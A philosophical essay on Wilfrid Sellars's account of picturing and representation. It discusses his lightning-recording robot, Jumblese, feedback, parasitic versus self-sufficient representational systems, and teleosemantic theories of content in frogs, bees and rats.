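Jumblese has no mark for redness or for being on top of something. A name in bold corresponds to a tomato that is red, and one name above another corresponds to one thing on top of another. A road map works the same way, because a circle's position shows that one city is north of another without any symbol for "north of". Akagi notes Sellars's remark that "the map belongs to a Jumblese dialect".

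The robot could keep its records in such a dialect too. Its tape might be a wide roll of paper on which distance across the roll stands for kilometres and distance along it for time. A round dot could stand for a flash and a square dot for a clap of thunder. The entry "::, 9, 15" would become a round dot 9 units across and 15 along, with no numerals, and each square dot would lie one unit across and one unit along from a round one.

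Sellars used Jumblese to show that predicates are dispensable, not to persuade people to give up English. If they are dispensable, we can also read an English sentence as we read a map. In "the tomato is red", the name "tomato" has the words "is red" after it, and we can regard this as a way of writing the name, like putting it in bold. The sentence then doesn't need a second object for "red" to picture.

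Jumblese makes it clear which features of the marks matter, but the marks still depend on a mode of projection. Bold type could equally well mean "ripe" or "heavy". Someone who did not know how people used the notation would see "tomato" written above "table" and not know what colour either thing was.

### Tolman's rats and Wiener's feedback

Sachs reads the robot as a combination of two ideas that appeared in print in 1948. One came from the psychologist Edward Tolman, who studied how rats learn mazes. Tolman argued that habits built up by reward could not explain everything the rats learned, and proposed that a rat has a map-like model of its surroundings, which it tests against experience and revises. Sellars was referring to cognitive maps by 1949, eleven years before he first wrote about picturing. Koons and Sachs think Tolman gave him a way to make Wittgenstein's picturing something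 science could study.

Tolman did not propose a mechanism that could build such a map. Sachs argues that Sellars found one in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, named by Norbert Wiener. Its central notion is feedback, in which a system measures the difference between what it is doing and what it is supposed to do, and uses that difference to adjust its next movement. On its way to the bridge at kilometre 12, the robot starts with a gap of 2 kilometres, narrows it to 1, and stops when it reaches 0. If the robot slides back down a wet slope, the gap grows and the motors run for longer.

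Good evidence supports this reading. Sellars owned a copy of Wiener's book, and he introduced his robot together with computing machines and guided missiles, which were stock examples in cybernetics. He ended the essay by identifying the intellect, as part of the real order, with the central nervous system. He wrote there that "recent cybernetic theory throws light on" how patterns in the brain picture the world.

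Sachs is less convincing when he writes that the groove of a phonograph record pictures sounds because of the feedback loops involved in making and using records. A simple turntable plays whatever is in the groove without checking the result against the original performance, and Sellars mentioned only the procedures of making and playing. Feedback is a feature of the robot, and is one of the main reasons its tape is only distantly like a record.

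Sachs also points out that a record preserves sound more faithfully than animal senses preserve what reaches them. A compressed music file, which discards some of the sound, would be a better comparison. The robot prints the same "::" for a faint flash and a brilliant one, so its marks do not match flashes one to one in every detail. The mapping is strictly a homomorphism, which keeps some relations but may merge items that differ. Sellars could accept this, since he held that pictures, like maps, can be more or less adequate.

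Koons and Sachs tie picturing even more closely to action. They find it puzzling that Sellars described maps as purely descriptive and yet thought their purpose was to guide travellers. In the 1960 design, a general resolution connects the description with the movement. Koons and Sachs think an animal needs no such premise. Someone who cares about staying alive can go straight from seeing an angry hippopotamus charging at her to leaping across a moat. An animal's inner state might represent a brown lion crouching in tall grass if we consider only the state's isomorphism with the animal's surroundings, but it represents a dangerous brown lion if we also consider the animal's tendency to flee.

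The same reasoning applies to the robot. One robot might take shelter from lightning while another drives towards it to take photographs. Both print "::" for the same flashes. If Koons and Sachs are right, the mark presents the flash as a threat in the first robot and as an opportunity in the second, even though it corresponds to the sky in the same way in both.

### What makes a picture incorrect

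In *Naturalism and Ontology* Sellars raised an objection to his own view. To call a picture correct is to judge it by a norm, whereas picturing is supposed to be a relation between things in nature. Such a relation either holds or does not, and it is hard to see how it could be mistaken. He replied with a principle he treated as an axiom: "Espousal of principles is reflected in uniformities of performance". People who accept that only red things should be called "red" train children until they conform. The rule is a norm, but the resulting regularity between red things and utterances of "red" is a matter of fact, and picturing consists of such regularities.

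This works for children with trainers, but nobody trains the robot. Akagi suggests another source of correctness, in Sellars's distinction between rules of action and rules of criticism. A person follows a rule of action because she grasps it, but a rule of criticism, such as "Clocks ought to strike on the quarter hour", can apply to things that grasp nothing. The clock's designer, maker and keeper have selected its behaviour to fit the pattern, much as natural selection has shaped the dances bees use to tell each other where food is. Nothing has selected the acceleration of a falling stone, so a stone cannot fall incorrectly. On this account, a false "::" is incorrect because the engineers chose wiring that prints "::" for lightning. The engineers would then be the source of the standard again, even though they do not read the tape.

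Feedback offers a standard of error that does not depend on the engineers. Suppose that sparks from a tram wire also make the robot print "::". As with the scratched record, the cause alone does not make the entry a mistake. But after a spark the robot expects thunder that never comes and takes shelter needlessly, as it did when its receiver was faulty. These responses suit lightning but not sparks, which is a reason to count the spark entry as an error. The reason is not decisive, because Sellars's wiring would cancel the generalization about thunder and leave the mark in use. After enough sparks, the robot would expect nothing in particular after printing "::", and the case for saying that the mark pictures lightning alone would be weaker.

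Sachs and Koons are not entirely consistent about errors of this kind. In his paper on cybernetics, Sachs allows that a bat that fails to catch a mosquito has made a mistake in a broad sense, although it has broken no rule among bats. But Koons and Sachs deny that a bird *ought not* to represent a monarch butterfly as edible. The bird will get a foul taste and may learn from it, but it does not have to answer to other birds. If we describe the robot as Koons and Sachs describe the bird, its false entry causes it trouble, but we can't say that the robot ought not to have made it.

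### Rorty's objection and the reply from feedback

The American philosopher Richard Rorty admired Sellars's account of meaning but thought that picturing explained nothing extra. We can already describe how people use the word "lightning" and what causes them to use it, and he saw nothing gained by adding that their sentences picture the lightning. Koons and Sachs call this the complaint that picturing is a "fifth wheel".

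Jay Rosenberg, who defended picturing in 1974, abandoned it and later returned to it, conceded part of this. Nobody can step outside language and compare a sentence with the bare world. To find out whether "a is red" is a correct picture, he wrote, we need only find out whether a is red. But then it is not clear what the notion of a picture adds.

Koons and Sachs accept that we cannot compare our picture with the world from outside, but they reply that picturing explains why people change their minds. Someone who expects a match to light after she dips it in water will be disappointed, like the traveller who drove south from Urbana to reach Chicago. The mismatch causes trouble for both of them without their having to make that comparison. Over time, Koons and Sachs argue, such failures push a system of representations towards a closer isomorphism with its surroundings.

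Rorty could answer that the match did not light because it was wet, and that we can say this without mentioning pictures. That may be enough for a person whose language we speak, since we can add that she had a false belief about wet matches. The robot is a better case for Sellars. An engineer might have two robots with the same motors and resolutions, one of which reaches shelter in storms far more often. She has no translation of either tape, so she cannot yet say that one robot has more true beliefs. But she can find out that the more successful robot's marks correspond more closely to the storms and that its movements depend on those marks, which explains why it does better. A neuroscientist studying a rat's brain is in much the same position. Picturing explains something in these cases, even if it adds little to what we can say about people whose words we already understand.

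### McDowell's objection

John McDowell objected in 1998 that Sellars was wrong to deny meaning a direct relation to the world. If "signifies" only compares words with words, then saying what "lightning" signifies does not relate the word to lightning, and Sellars needs a separate causal relation to connect thought with things. McDowell saw no need for this extra relation. He held that a speaker of English who says that "lightning" refers to lightning relates a word to something in the sky, and that she can do so without stepping outside her language or believing in immaterial forms.

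Sellars resisted because he was a nominalist. As Koons and Sachs explain, he thought that treating meaning as a relation between mind and world leads to a belief in properties, essences and other abstract objects. This argument is more persuasive for a word like "red" than for one like "lightning". "Lightning" can refer to flashes, which are particular events, but if "red" also has to refer to something, redness is an obvious candidate. Jumblese was meant to remove the need for redness.

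Sachs replies that Sellars did not cut thought off from the world. In the scientific image of human beings, a creature's mind is still connected to the world through the relation that feedback maintains between its inner states and its environment. Words such as "means" and "refers" instead help speakers coordinate with each other. In Sachs's example, a person who says that Carl believes geese are ducks is partly predicting how Carl will behave around waterfowl, and partly pointing out that his picture of them conflicts with sound taxonomy.

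Sachs's account of feedback answers the charge that Sellars left thought with no connection to the world, but McDowell's complaint was about meaning. He could accept that account and still ask how a causal connection between "::" and a flash could make the mark mean lightning. Sellars did not think it could do so alone. For "::" to mean lightning, its connections with the robot's other marks and movements must also be enough like the connections "lightning" has in our speech and action. As Akagi argues about translation, how much likeness is enough depends on what we want the comparison for.

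## Parasitic and self-sufficient systems

In 1960 Sellars argued that the robot's tape is a map only because of what the rest of the robot does with it. About twenty years later he turned this idea into a general theory and applied it to animals. *Mental events* (Sellars, 1981) uses the term "representational system" for anything that represents objects as having some character or standing in some relation. His book *Naturalism and Ontology*, from the same period, develops the theory using road maps and a rocket as examples.

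A representational system has to pick out objects and present them as being a certain way. A circle on a road map picks out Chicago, and its size and position present the city as populous and north of Urbana. Sellars called these functions referring and characterizing. An English sentence refers with its subject and characterizes with its predicate, but O'Shea quotes Sellars's "fundamental thesis" that creatures without language perform both functions without subjects or predicates.

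As Akagi notes, maps, languages, animals and people are all representational systems under this definition. But Sellars thought they differ in what they depend on. He called the map "a parasitical RS" (representational system) and wrote that it "depends for its mappishness on its use by human RSs".

A road map can't add new roads to itself or track the driver's location, and it guides her only when she combines it with her location and her wish to go somewhere. In a passage from *Naturalism and Ontology* that Koons and Sachs quote, Sellars wrote that the point of a map is "to translate into sentences" that fit with our talk about getting from one place to another.

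A rabbit does all of this for itself. In an example from Koons and Sachs, a rabbit arrives at a landmark and updates its position on its inner map, which changes what it will do next. If it meets danger, it will run one way from the landmark to shelter, and if it gets hungry, it will go another way to a berry bush. The rabbit's inner map needs a user as much as the driver's paper map does, but that user is the rest of the rabbit.

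### Two conditions on an inner map

Sellars gave two conditions for an animal's inner state to be a map of a place. The state must be "structurally similar" to the place, and it must be connected with the animal's other map-states and its movements so that together they amount to a strategy for finding the place.

Neither condition is enough without the other. Some cells in a rabbit's gut might happen to have the same layout as the local burrows, but the rabbit doesn't use them to get home. A male moth can reach a distant female by flying upwind whenever he smells her scent. This strategy doesn't require anything inside him to be arranged like the female and the trees around her, so he may not have a map.

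Akagi identifies structural similarity with what Sellars had called picturing, and the strategy with the mode of projection. Brandhoff adds that the strategy determines the rule for comparing the map with the world. Suppose a rabbit's inner map gets the directions of the burrows right but not their distances. If the rabbit always runs in the right direction until it sees the burrow, its strategy doesn't use distance, and we have no reason to say that its map gets the distances wrong. If it runs a set number of paces and then dives, its map does misrepresent the distances, and the rabbit will dive in the wrong place. This answers Newman's puzzle about structure better than Russell could, because the animal's movements depend on some relations between the burrows and not on others.

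Sellars gave a similar account of characterizing. An animal represents things as red, say, because it has a strategy for finding red things. The account works well for berries and nests, but less well for things that nobody could find. The flash of lightning that the robot recorded at kilometre 9 is over, so no strategy will lead the robot to it. Sellars can reply that the entry still belongs to a strategy, since the robot uses it to predict thunder and to choose a bridge. But then "finding" has to cover any successful dealing with a thing or its effects, which makes the condition less precise.

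### The rat and the rocket

Sellars also discussed a rat that has learned to leap at panels with triangles painted on them. Triangles cause some inner state in the rat, and that state makes it leap. Sellars thought this was not enough for even the most primitive concept of a triangle. The rat would also need a tendency to move from that state to another that represented the thing as three-sided or as having pointed edges.

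A further experiment could look for this tendency by first teaching the rat, with shapes other than triangles, that pointed corners prick its feet. If the rat lands in the middle of the next triangle it meets, its state for triangles is probably connected with its state for points. If it lands just anywhere on it, the connection is probably missing, and its leap looks more like a trained reflex.

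How much connection is enough depends partly on our purposes. Akagi suggests we might count the rat's state as its version of "this is triangular" while denying that the rat has our concept of a triangle, since it could never learn the theorems about when two triangles are congruent.

The rat's inferences need not involve logic. Sellars distinguished "Humean" inference, in which one representation simply leads to another, from "Aristotelian" inference, which uses words such as "if" and "any". Koons and Sachs give his example of an animal that represents smoke here and may then represent fire nearby. Only a creature with logical vocabulary can also represent the general rule that wherever there is smoke, there is fire nearby, and argue with others about whether it is true.

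Sellars wrote that every such system is a "primitive or sophisticated form" of an organism that perceives, infers, remembers, wants and acts, and that these features are "essentially connected". For example, a rat that remembers where the food was won't move if it wants nothing, and a hungry rat with no memory of the maze and no sense of where it is can only wander.

The rocket in *Naturalism and Ontology* is a simpler, nonliving case. It uses an inner map to adjust its flight path to its surroundings. As Brandhoff reconstructs the design, one part of such a system is the map, and another combines goals with sections of the map to produce actions. Philosophers call this pattern of reasoning a practical syllogism. For example, if the rocket's goal is to reach a target and its map places the target three degrees to the left of its present course, it turns three degrees to the left.

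Suppose the rocket calculates its position by detecting a ridge, and its map puts the ridge one kilometre too far west. When the rocket passes over the ridge, it will calculate a position one kilometre west of its true one, and so it will land one kilometre too far east. The map's error changes where the rocket lands even if nobody on the ground looks at the map.

The rocket has states that function as perceiving, remembering, inferring and acting, but it is harder to say that it wants anything. It has a goal in the sense that it corrects its course until it reaches the target, but its crew chose the target, and reaching it destroys the rocket. The rocket has a want if a want is just a state that combines with a map to produce movement, but probably not if a want requires that something can go well or badly for the system. Sellars's use of the example suggests the weaker requirement, while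 the word "organism" in his formula suggests the stronger one.

### Does the formula leave room for maps?

Akagi points out a tension in "Mental Events". Sellars counted the map as a representational system, though a parasitical one. But according to his formula, every representational system is some form of perceiving, wanting and acting organism, and a map of Michigan is not an organism.

Akagi's solution relies on the words "primitive or sophisticated". Sophisticated systems are organisms that can perceive, infer, remember, want and act without another organism doing these things for them. Primitive systems need such help. Paper maps are primitive, and so are the individual states of an animal, such as a rat's inner map of a maze.

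This makes the passages consistent, but it is a strained reading of the formula. We wouldn't normally call a steering wheel a primitive form of car because it is useless without the rest of the car. O'Shea reads the passage more simply, taking "RS" in the formula to mean "animal representational system", so that the formula does not apply to maps. That is probably closer to what Sellars had in mind, since animals were his subject in this part of the paper.

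Akagi's reading is still useful because it groups the paper map with the rat's inner map, which also can't perceive or want anything by itself. The inner map represents because the rest of the rat uses it, just as the paper map represents because people use it. So the distinction between the robot and its tape applies here too, since the rat is self-sufficient but none of its individual states is. Akagi also remarks that a person reading a map might be several representational systems in layers, or "one RS with lots of moving parts". On the second description, the driver and her map together are self-sufficient, and the map is one of the parts.

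### Why not everything can be parasitic

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness. A state has original intentionality if it is about something in its own right, and derived intentionality if it gets its aboutness from the thoughts or conventions of others. The usual example of derived intentionality is a written sentence. A sentence about Chicago is about Chicago only because people write and read it that way.

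Seibt (2016), in *How to Naturalize Sensory Consciousness and Intentionality within a Process Monism*, takes Sellars's basic idea to be that content is a way of functioning. Content belongs primarily to episodes, such as someone's saying or thinking something, and linguistic expressions have meaning "only derivatively", through the part they play in such episodes. On this view, a state's intentionality is original if the functioning that gives it content is the system's own, and thoughts need no special ingredient that ink lacks.

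The distinction suggests an argument that some system must be self-sufficient:

1. Some things represent. A road map, for instance, represents Chicago as north of Urbana.
2. A parasitic system represents only because another system uses it or could use it.
3. A user can lend content only if it has content itself. The driver could not take a circle to stand for Chicago if none of her own states were about Chicago.
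4. If the user is parasitic too, it needs a further user, which must also have content.
5. This chain cannot go on for ever or run in a circle, because each system would then be passing on content that none of them had to begin with.
6. So at least one system represents without needing another system to use it.

An endless chain is not a serious possibility, since only finitely many animals and machines have ever existed. The claims about lenders and circles are easier to doubt.

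A record player uses a groove without having any states that are about music, so a user seems not to need content. The same seems true of Sellars's own robot, because the wiring that reads its tape has no thoughts about lightning. If the wiring needed such thoughts, we would have to ask what reads them. But these cases don't support the view that everything is parasitic. If parts without content can give a vehicle content by using it, the content isn't borrowed but arises in the combination of vehicle and user. If nothing outside that combination has to read it, the combination is self-sufficient. The requirement that a lender have content applies to drivers who read maps, but not to wiring that reads a tape.

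### Bickhard's Morse code

The American theorist Mark Bickhard has made a related argument about codes. In Morse code, three dots stand for the letter S, which is useful because a telegraph can send dots but not the shape of a letter. But the dots stand for S only for someone who already knows the letter S. A telegraph clerk who knew the alphabet could learn the code from a table matching each letter with its dots and dashes. Someone who had never come across the letter S would learn from the table only that three dots go with a certain squiggle.

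Bickhard calls a representation of this kind an encoding. An encoding lets us replace one vehicle with another while keeping the content, so it can't be the original source of content. We can define one code in terms of a second and the second in terms of a third, but if all of them are encodings, the last one has nothing to stand in for. It is true that its symbol stands for whatever it stands for, but saying so doesn't give the symbol any content.

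The example challenges the idea that a mind could consist entirely of inner symbols that get their meaning from a code. It is less of a challenge to Sellars. For an engineer with a manual, the robot's "::" is an encoding, because she already has the word "lightning" and the manual matches the mark with it. The robot has no other sign for lightning that "::" could replace. If the mark has content for the robot, that content must come from how the robot prints and responds to it.

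Bickhard's positive view, known as interactivism, also resembles Sellars's. It holds that representation begins with a system's readiness to interact with its surroundings, and Brandhoff reports that Seibt has drawn attention to the resemblance. Both would say that three dots, the Morse code for "S", are a poor model for a rat's inner states. Morse code requires someone who already understands letters, but a rat has to get by without anyone who already understands its inner map.

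### Could the chain end in a community or a circle?

Money is a reason to doubt that there can be no content in a circle where each member borrows it from another. A shopkeeper accepts a banknote because she expects her supplier to accept it, and the supplier accepts it because he expects his workers to. The workers accept it because they can spend it at the shop. The note does have value, but only because people accept it from one another in this way. Perhaps a community can likewise give its members' words a meaning that no member could supply alone.

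Richard Rorty's reading of Sellars is close to this idea. In *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds*, O'Shea (2017) quotes Rorty's comparison between a child who enters the community of speakers and a person who turns eighteen. The eighteen-year-old acquires rights and responsibilities because her relations with others have changed, not because something has changed inside her. In Rorty's view, the child acquires knowledge and concepts in the same way. Sellars had encouraged this reading in 1956 when he wrote that all awareness of sorts and facts, and even of particular things, "is a linguistic affair". If that were true without qualification, all parasitic representation would ultimately depend on a community of speakers.

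Sellars later qualified this view. In "Mental Events" he called the idea of awareness before language "perfectly intelligible" and said that natural selection could produce creatures that make inner maps, as it has produced bees. His later view is more plausible, because people must be able to hear one another, tell words apart and remember who said what before they can form a community of speakers. Similarly, banknotes have value only among people who already want things, such as bread.

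Some content can still come from a community. Koons and Sachs, following Robert Brandom, argue that many thoughts are impossible without a suitable language. One of their examples is the inference that a thing has a negative charge because it is an electron. A schoolchild who makes this inference relies on physicists she has never met. This fits Sachs's view that picturing depends on a single creature's feedback, while signifying depends on coordination between creatures. On his account, the schoolchild may get the meaning of "electron" from her community, but she can represent the stairs she is walking down without the community's help.

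To consider borrowed content on its own, suppose two machines are connected only to each other. One turns rows of dots into rows of dashes, and the other turns the dashes back into dots, so each uses what the other produces. We could read the rows as weather reports or as chess moves, and the machines would behave in exactly the same way. Their behavior gives us no reason to prefer either reading, so it is hard to see how the marks could have any content of their own.

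Suppose we give the machine that makes dashes a lightning detector, and give the other machine wheels and a tendency to drive them both under a bridge. Neither machine can both detect lightning and move, but the pair can do what Sellars's robot does, and there is as good a case for saying that their marks are about lightning. The two machines end the chain because together they make up one self-sufficient system. The argument therefore shows, at most, that some system has content that does not come from outside it. That system need not be a single organism or machine.

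### Parasitic, derived, conventional and unused

Whether a vehicle is parasitic depends on what it needs in order to represent, and whether its content is derived depends on where that content came from. The difference is easy to miss with a road map, which is parasitic and has derived content. The rocket in flight isn't parasitic, because nobody needs to read its inner map, but if engineers copied that map from their own surveys, at least some of its content is derived. The rat's map of a maze is parasitic, because it represents nothing apart from the rest of the rat. But its content isn't derived, since it didn't come from anybody else's thoughts.

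A vehicle is conventional if people could have used a different one for the same purpose and use this one because others do. English words are conventional, but a person who silently works out a route in English doesn't need anyone else to interpret her thoughts. Someone who ties a knot in her handkerchief to remind herself to buy stamps makes a sign that follows no convention and depends entirely on her, so nobody else can tell her what it was for if she forgets.

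A parasitic vehicle also need not be in use, like the road map in the glove compartment. But Akagi explains that for Sellars nothing can be a map if there is no way to use it. This condition has to be strict, because a forester could use the rings of any tree to tell its age, and we could use almost anything as a map of Illinois if we invented a suitable rule. For the theory to exclude these cases, "could use" has to mean that someone already has a way of reading the vehicle, not just that someone could invent one.

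### Testing the definitions

An unread map usually passes this test, because millions of people know how to read road maps. A harder case is a surveyor who draws a map in a private notation, shows it to nobody and dies. Nobody alive can read the map, so we might say that it stopped being a map when she died. But if her niece later works out the notation from the surveyor's other papers, she seems to discover what the map represents rather than decide it, and she could get it wrong. This suggests that how someone used a vehicle, or meant to use it, can still fix its content when nobody can use it any more. Sellars's remark that maps depend on use leaves open whether past use is enough.

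3:16 AM's *Note on Philosophical Perspectives by Wilfred Sellars 7 Notes on Intentionality* compares a diagram of bus routes with a child's drawing that happens to have the same lines. If the bus company posts a detour, travellers can use the diagram to work out that they should change buses two stops earlier. The drawing is not about the city in the same way, because it has no place in a practice of checking and correcting such diagrams. If a lost traveller used the drawing to get across town, it would represent the city for her, and a missing stop would be a mistake, although the child had made no mistake in leaving it out.

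An accidental map inside an animal is a harder case. A rat might be born, by a developmental accident, with a pattern in its brain that matches a maze it has never seen. When someone puts the rat into the maze, the pattern guides it straight to the food. The pattern is structurally similar to the maze and is part of a strategy for finding the food, so it meets both of Sellars's conditions for being a map. But Sellars also tied correctness to selection, and nothing selected this rat's pattern, so his account implies that the map could be neither right nor wrong. The same difficulty arises for theories that base content on biological function.

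When a record plays in an empty house, the player provides a working mode of projection. But by Sellars's formula the record and player together are not self-sufficient, since they don't remember the tune or want to hear it, and the groove represents the music only because people could listen to it. In this respect, a record playing to nobody is like a record on a shelf. The example also shows that Sellars designed his conditions for maps, since it isn't clear what a strategy for finding a symphony would be.

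A simple thermostat has a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools and switches on the furnace. It responds to temperature and acts on it, and the furnace's heat feeds back to the strip. Koons and Sachs's account still excludes it, because they require a system's states to lead to other inner states as well as to action, and the thermostat has no other inner states. Suppose a draught keeps the strip at 17 degrees while the rest of the room is at 20. The furnace overheats the room, and the people in it are uncomfortable. The thermostat has no other records that the error could make wrong, so there is little reason to call the mistake the thermostat's own.

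A more elaborate thermostat might store the temperature every few minutes, learn that the house gets cold soon after the front door opens, and start the furnace when it detects the door opening. It would then have a memory and make something like a Humean inference. It would also have an error of its own to correct if the family started coming in by the back door. It still seems to lack a want, because the householder chose the setting and nothing goes badly for the thermostat when the house is cold. The same doubt arose about the rocket, and anyone who accepts the rocket as a self-sufficient system should probably accept this thermostat as a very primitive one.

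In the bee dance, the user is outside the animal that makes the sign. A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and runs across the comb, waggling her body. The angle of her run from the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun, and a longer run means the food is further away. Other bees follow the dance and fly out to look for the food. The dance is parasitic, since it would represent nothing without bees that could follow it. But it doesn't depend on thoughts or agreements, so its content is not derived or conventional in the senses above. O'Shea explains that, for Sellars, biological function does for such creatures what the norms of a language do for us. Natural selection shaped the dance but didn't lend it content, because natural selection has no thoughts and doesn't interpret the dance.

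We can regard a foraging bee as a self-sufficient system if she uses an inner map to find her way between the hive and the flowers. For the dance, the colony is the better candidate, since one bee has been to the clover and others act on her report. If she danced at the wrong angle, the others would search the wrong field and the colony would go short of food. A beekeeper who had learned to read the dance could also find the clover, but the bees would still get there if the beekeeper misread it.

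## When the user is a part of the system

The bees that follow a dance are easy to identify as its users, because they crowd round the dancer and then fly to the clover. The user of a bee's inner map is harder to find. Inside her head, one group of nerve cells sets off another, and the last group sets off her wings. In a row of falling dominoes, the fourth also sets off the fifth, but the fifth doesn't use the fourth, and the fourth represents nothing to it. So anyone who holds that the rest of an animal uses its inner map has to explain how using a state differs from merely being caused by it.

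### The little man in the head

If a user inside the system has to understand what it reads, as a driver understands a road map, it is what philosophers call a homunculus, Latin for "little man". The objection is that a homunculus explains nothing. Suppose a rat finds its way through a maze because a little rat in its head looks at a map. The little rat must then have states of its own that are about the maze. If those states need a still smaller reader, the regress of users starts again. If they don't, the big rat's states could also have been about the maze without a reader.

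The usual reply is that a simple mechanism can use a state without understanding it, as the wiring of Sellars's robot uses the tape. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the difference engine, Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century design for a calculator made of cogs. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and these differences grow by 2 each time. To find the next square, such an engine adds 2 to 7, then adds the resulting 9 to 16 to get 25. The wheels that do the second addition use the 9 produced by the first, but they respond only to how far their neighbours have turned and have no understanding of arithmetic.

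This stops the regress, but the wheels stand for numbers only because Babbage and his readers took them to. Shea admits a similar problem in the science of the mind. He writes that we know how a machine can process symbols in a way that respects their meaning, but we have no clear idea how symbols could have a meaning that doesn't come from an outside interpreter.

Around 1990 the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion and proposed doing without representation altogether. In his robot Allen, one layer of circuits avoided obstacles, a second made the robot wander, and a third sent it to explore distant places. No central part received a picture of the world and decided what to do. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, argues that Brooks's real change was to give up the central controller. Another of Brooks's robots, Toto, built a map as it wandered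 and tracked its position on the map. The map guided Toto's movements, although no separate inner agent consulted it.

But if a user need not understand anything, we risk finding users everywhere. Tonneau, reviewing William Ramsey's 2007 book on what makes something a representation, notes that with loose enough language we could say the stomach represents mathematical functions while it digests. Müller describes a stone that hangs from a tree at an Australian club. According to the sign beside it, a wet stone means rain and a swinging stone means wind. The branch probably sags a little more when the stone is wet, so the branch responds to the rain through the stone, but it doesn't use the stone to find out about the weather.

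An example from the American philosopher Fred Dretske helps to show what the branch lacks. In *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), he imagined covering a hole in his wall with a picture of a black horse. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well, so what the picture shows has nothing to do with how it works. Dretske required an inner representation to be able to control behaviour through the properties that make it a representation.

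*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, applies a similar distinction to brains. A stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not by representing prey to the frog. Stimulating the right neurons might make the frog snap at a worm that isn't there, and this effect would depend on what the neurons' activity represents. The survey defines a user modestly, as "the process or entity that the representation feeds into" and that performs the task in question. The branch has no task, so it isn't a user. The frog's tongue does seem to have a task, but nobody assigned it, and an account of inner users has to explain where such tasks come from.

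### What the frog's eye detects

Certain cells in a frog's visual system fire when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog then snaps at the object. In a pond the object is often a fly, but a frog will also snap at and swallow a lead pellet that someone tosses past it.

If the firing represents a fly, then it misrepresented the pellet. If it represents a small, dark, moving thing, it was correct, and any mistake came later. We could also say that it represents "a fly, or a pellet, or whatever else sets it off", but then it could never be wrong. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The scratched record raised the same problem for causal accounts of content, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) raises it for accounts based on correlation.

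Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He defined a representational system as any system whose function is to indicate the condition of something else. This includes a car's tachometer, a doorbell and a nerve cell. He later sorted such systems into three types, which *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises.

In Type I, we supply both the signs and their functions. When a football coach explains a move by pushing coins around a table, the coins indicate nothing about the players by themselves, and one of them is the goalkeeper only because she says so. Maps and codes also belong here. In Type II, nature supplies the signs and we supply the functions. The needle of a fuel gauge moves with the level of petrol whatever anyone thinks about it, but it also moves with the current in the wire. Its function is to indicate the petrol level because that is what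 the carmaker wanted to know. In Type III, the signs have functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. By this classification, Sellars's robot leaves the factory as a Type II system, even though it reads its own tape.

Dretske thought that learning could create functions of the third type. A young toad might have a brain state that indicates black and yellow stripes but has no effect on what the toad eats. After the toad snaps at a few bumblebees and is stung, the state makes it hold back, and the state has this effect because it indicated insects that sting. On Dretske's view, the state has now acquired the function of indicating them, and what it indicates helps to explain the toad's behaviour, an explanatory role that was missing from the horse picture on the wall.

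The frog's fly detector is a harder case for Dretske, because frogs are born with it. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, quotes correspondence in which Dretske denied that there can be innate concepts or beliefs. On that view, even if evolution gave the detector a function, the frog would not believe anything about flies. Dretske also warned against inflating a detector's function beyond what the facts support. If we apply this warning strictly, the detector's firing is about a small, dark, moving thing, since the cells never distinguished flies from other things like that. The signal is then not false when a pellet triggers it, even though the pellet harms the frog.

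**Millikan's consumers.** Ruth Millikan, who had studied with Sellars, looked at a signal's consumer, the mechanism that responds to it, instead of the signal's causes. Sachs describes her theory, known as teleosemantics, as a development of Sellars's picturing. Sellars took the standards of correctness for language from rules that people follow and teach. Millikan held that nature has its own norms, and that picturing governed by them is enough for a state to be about something, even if the creature cannot draw inferences from it.

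Papineau's *Teleosemantics* illustrates the account with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. The leopard call makes monkeys run up trees, the eagle call makes them look up, and the snake call makes them look down. The monkey that calls is the producer of the sign, and the monkeys that respond are its consumers. Running up a tree protects a monkey from a leopard, so the leopard call is true when a leopard is nearby. If a caller mistakes a large dog for a leopard, the call is false, even if the caller always makes that mistake.

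In the frog, the producer and consumer are parts of one animal. The consumer is the machinery that aims the tongue and swallows what it catches. Its "proper function", in Millikan's term, is whatever such machinery did in the past that helps to explain why frogs still have it, namely feeding them. It could feed them only when the tongue landed on something edible. So the firing represents frog food at that place, and is false when a pellet is there instead.

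On this account, it doesn't matter how often the signal is right. If only one moving speck in ten were edible, the signal would still represent food, as long as the edible specks kept frogs alive. This is an advantage, because frequencies alone don't settle what a sign means. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* give the example of a red face, which can be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

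Sachs adds that Millikan thought simple signals both describe and direct. She called them "pushmi-pullyu representations", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The frog's signal describes food as being at a certain place and directs a snap there, and the frog cannot have the description without the direction.

Daniel Dennett defended rich descriptions like "frog food" against the objection that they credit a signal with more than the animal can discriminate. He used an example from the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. Many animals, from fish to humans, are especially sensitive to patterns that are symmetrical about a vertical line. In nature, almost the only thing that looks like this is another animal facing the viewer. An engineer designing a predator detector for a fish might well choose a symmetry detector, because it is fast, and accept some false alarms.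 Saying only that it detects symmetry would not explain why the fish gets ready to flee.

Dennett's argument is a good explanation of why the detector exists, but "small, dark and moving" is a better description for predicting what a frog will snap at. Baker and colleagues mention studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts that shared only the general shape and movement of worms. They report that the dispute over the signal's content continues decades after researchers found the cells. So knowing that the frog uses a state does not settle exactly what the state represents.

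**Shea's exploited relations.** Nicholas Shea's account keeps the idea of function but gives a larger role to the relation between the inner state and the world. To represent, a system must have a task, roughly an outcome that it produces reliably across varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised. Shea recognises natural selection, learning with feedback, and the outcome's contribution to an organism's own survival as such processes. The system must also have inner states that bear a useful relation to the world, and it must exploit that relation to perform the task.

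The frog can catch flies at various distances and angles, and catching them kept its ancestors alive. The firing correlates with the presence and position of flies, and this correlation explains how the tongue so often lands on food. The firing also correlates with passing pellets, but that correlation has never helped frogs get food. So firing in response to a pellet again counts as a mistake.

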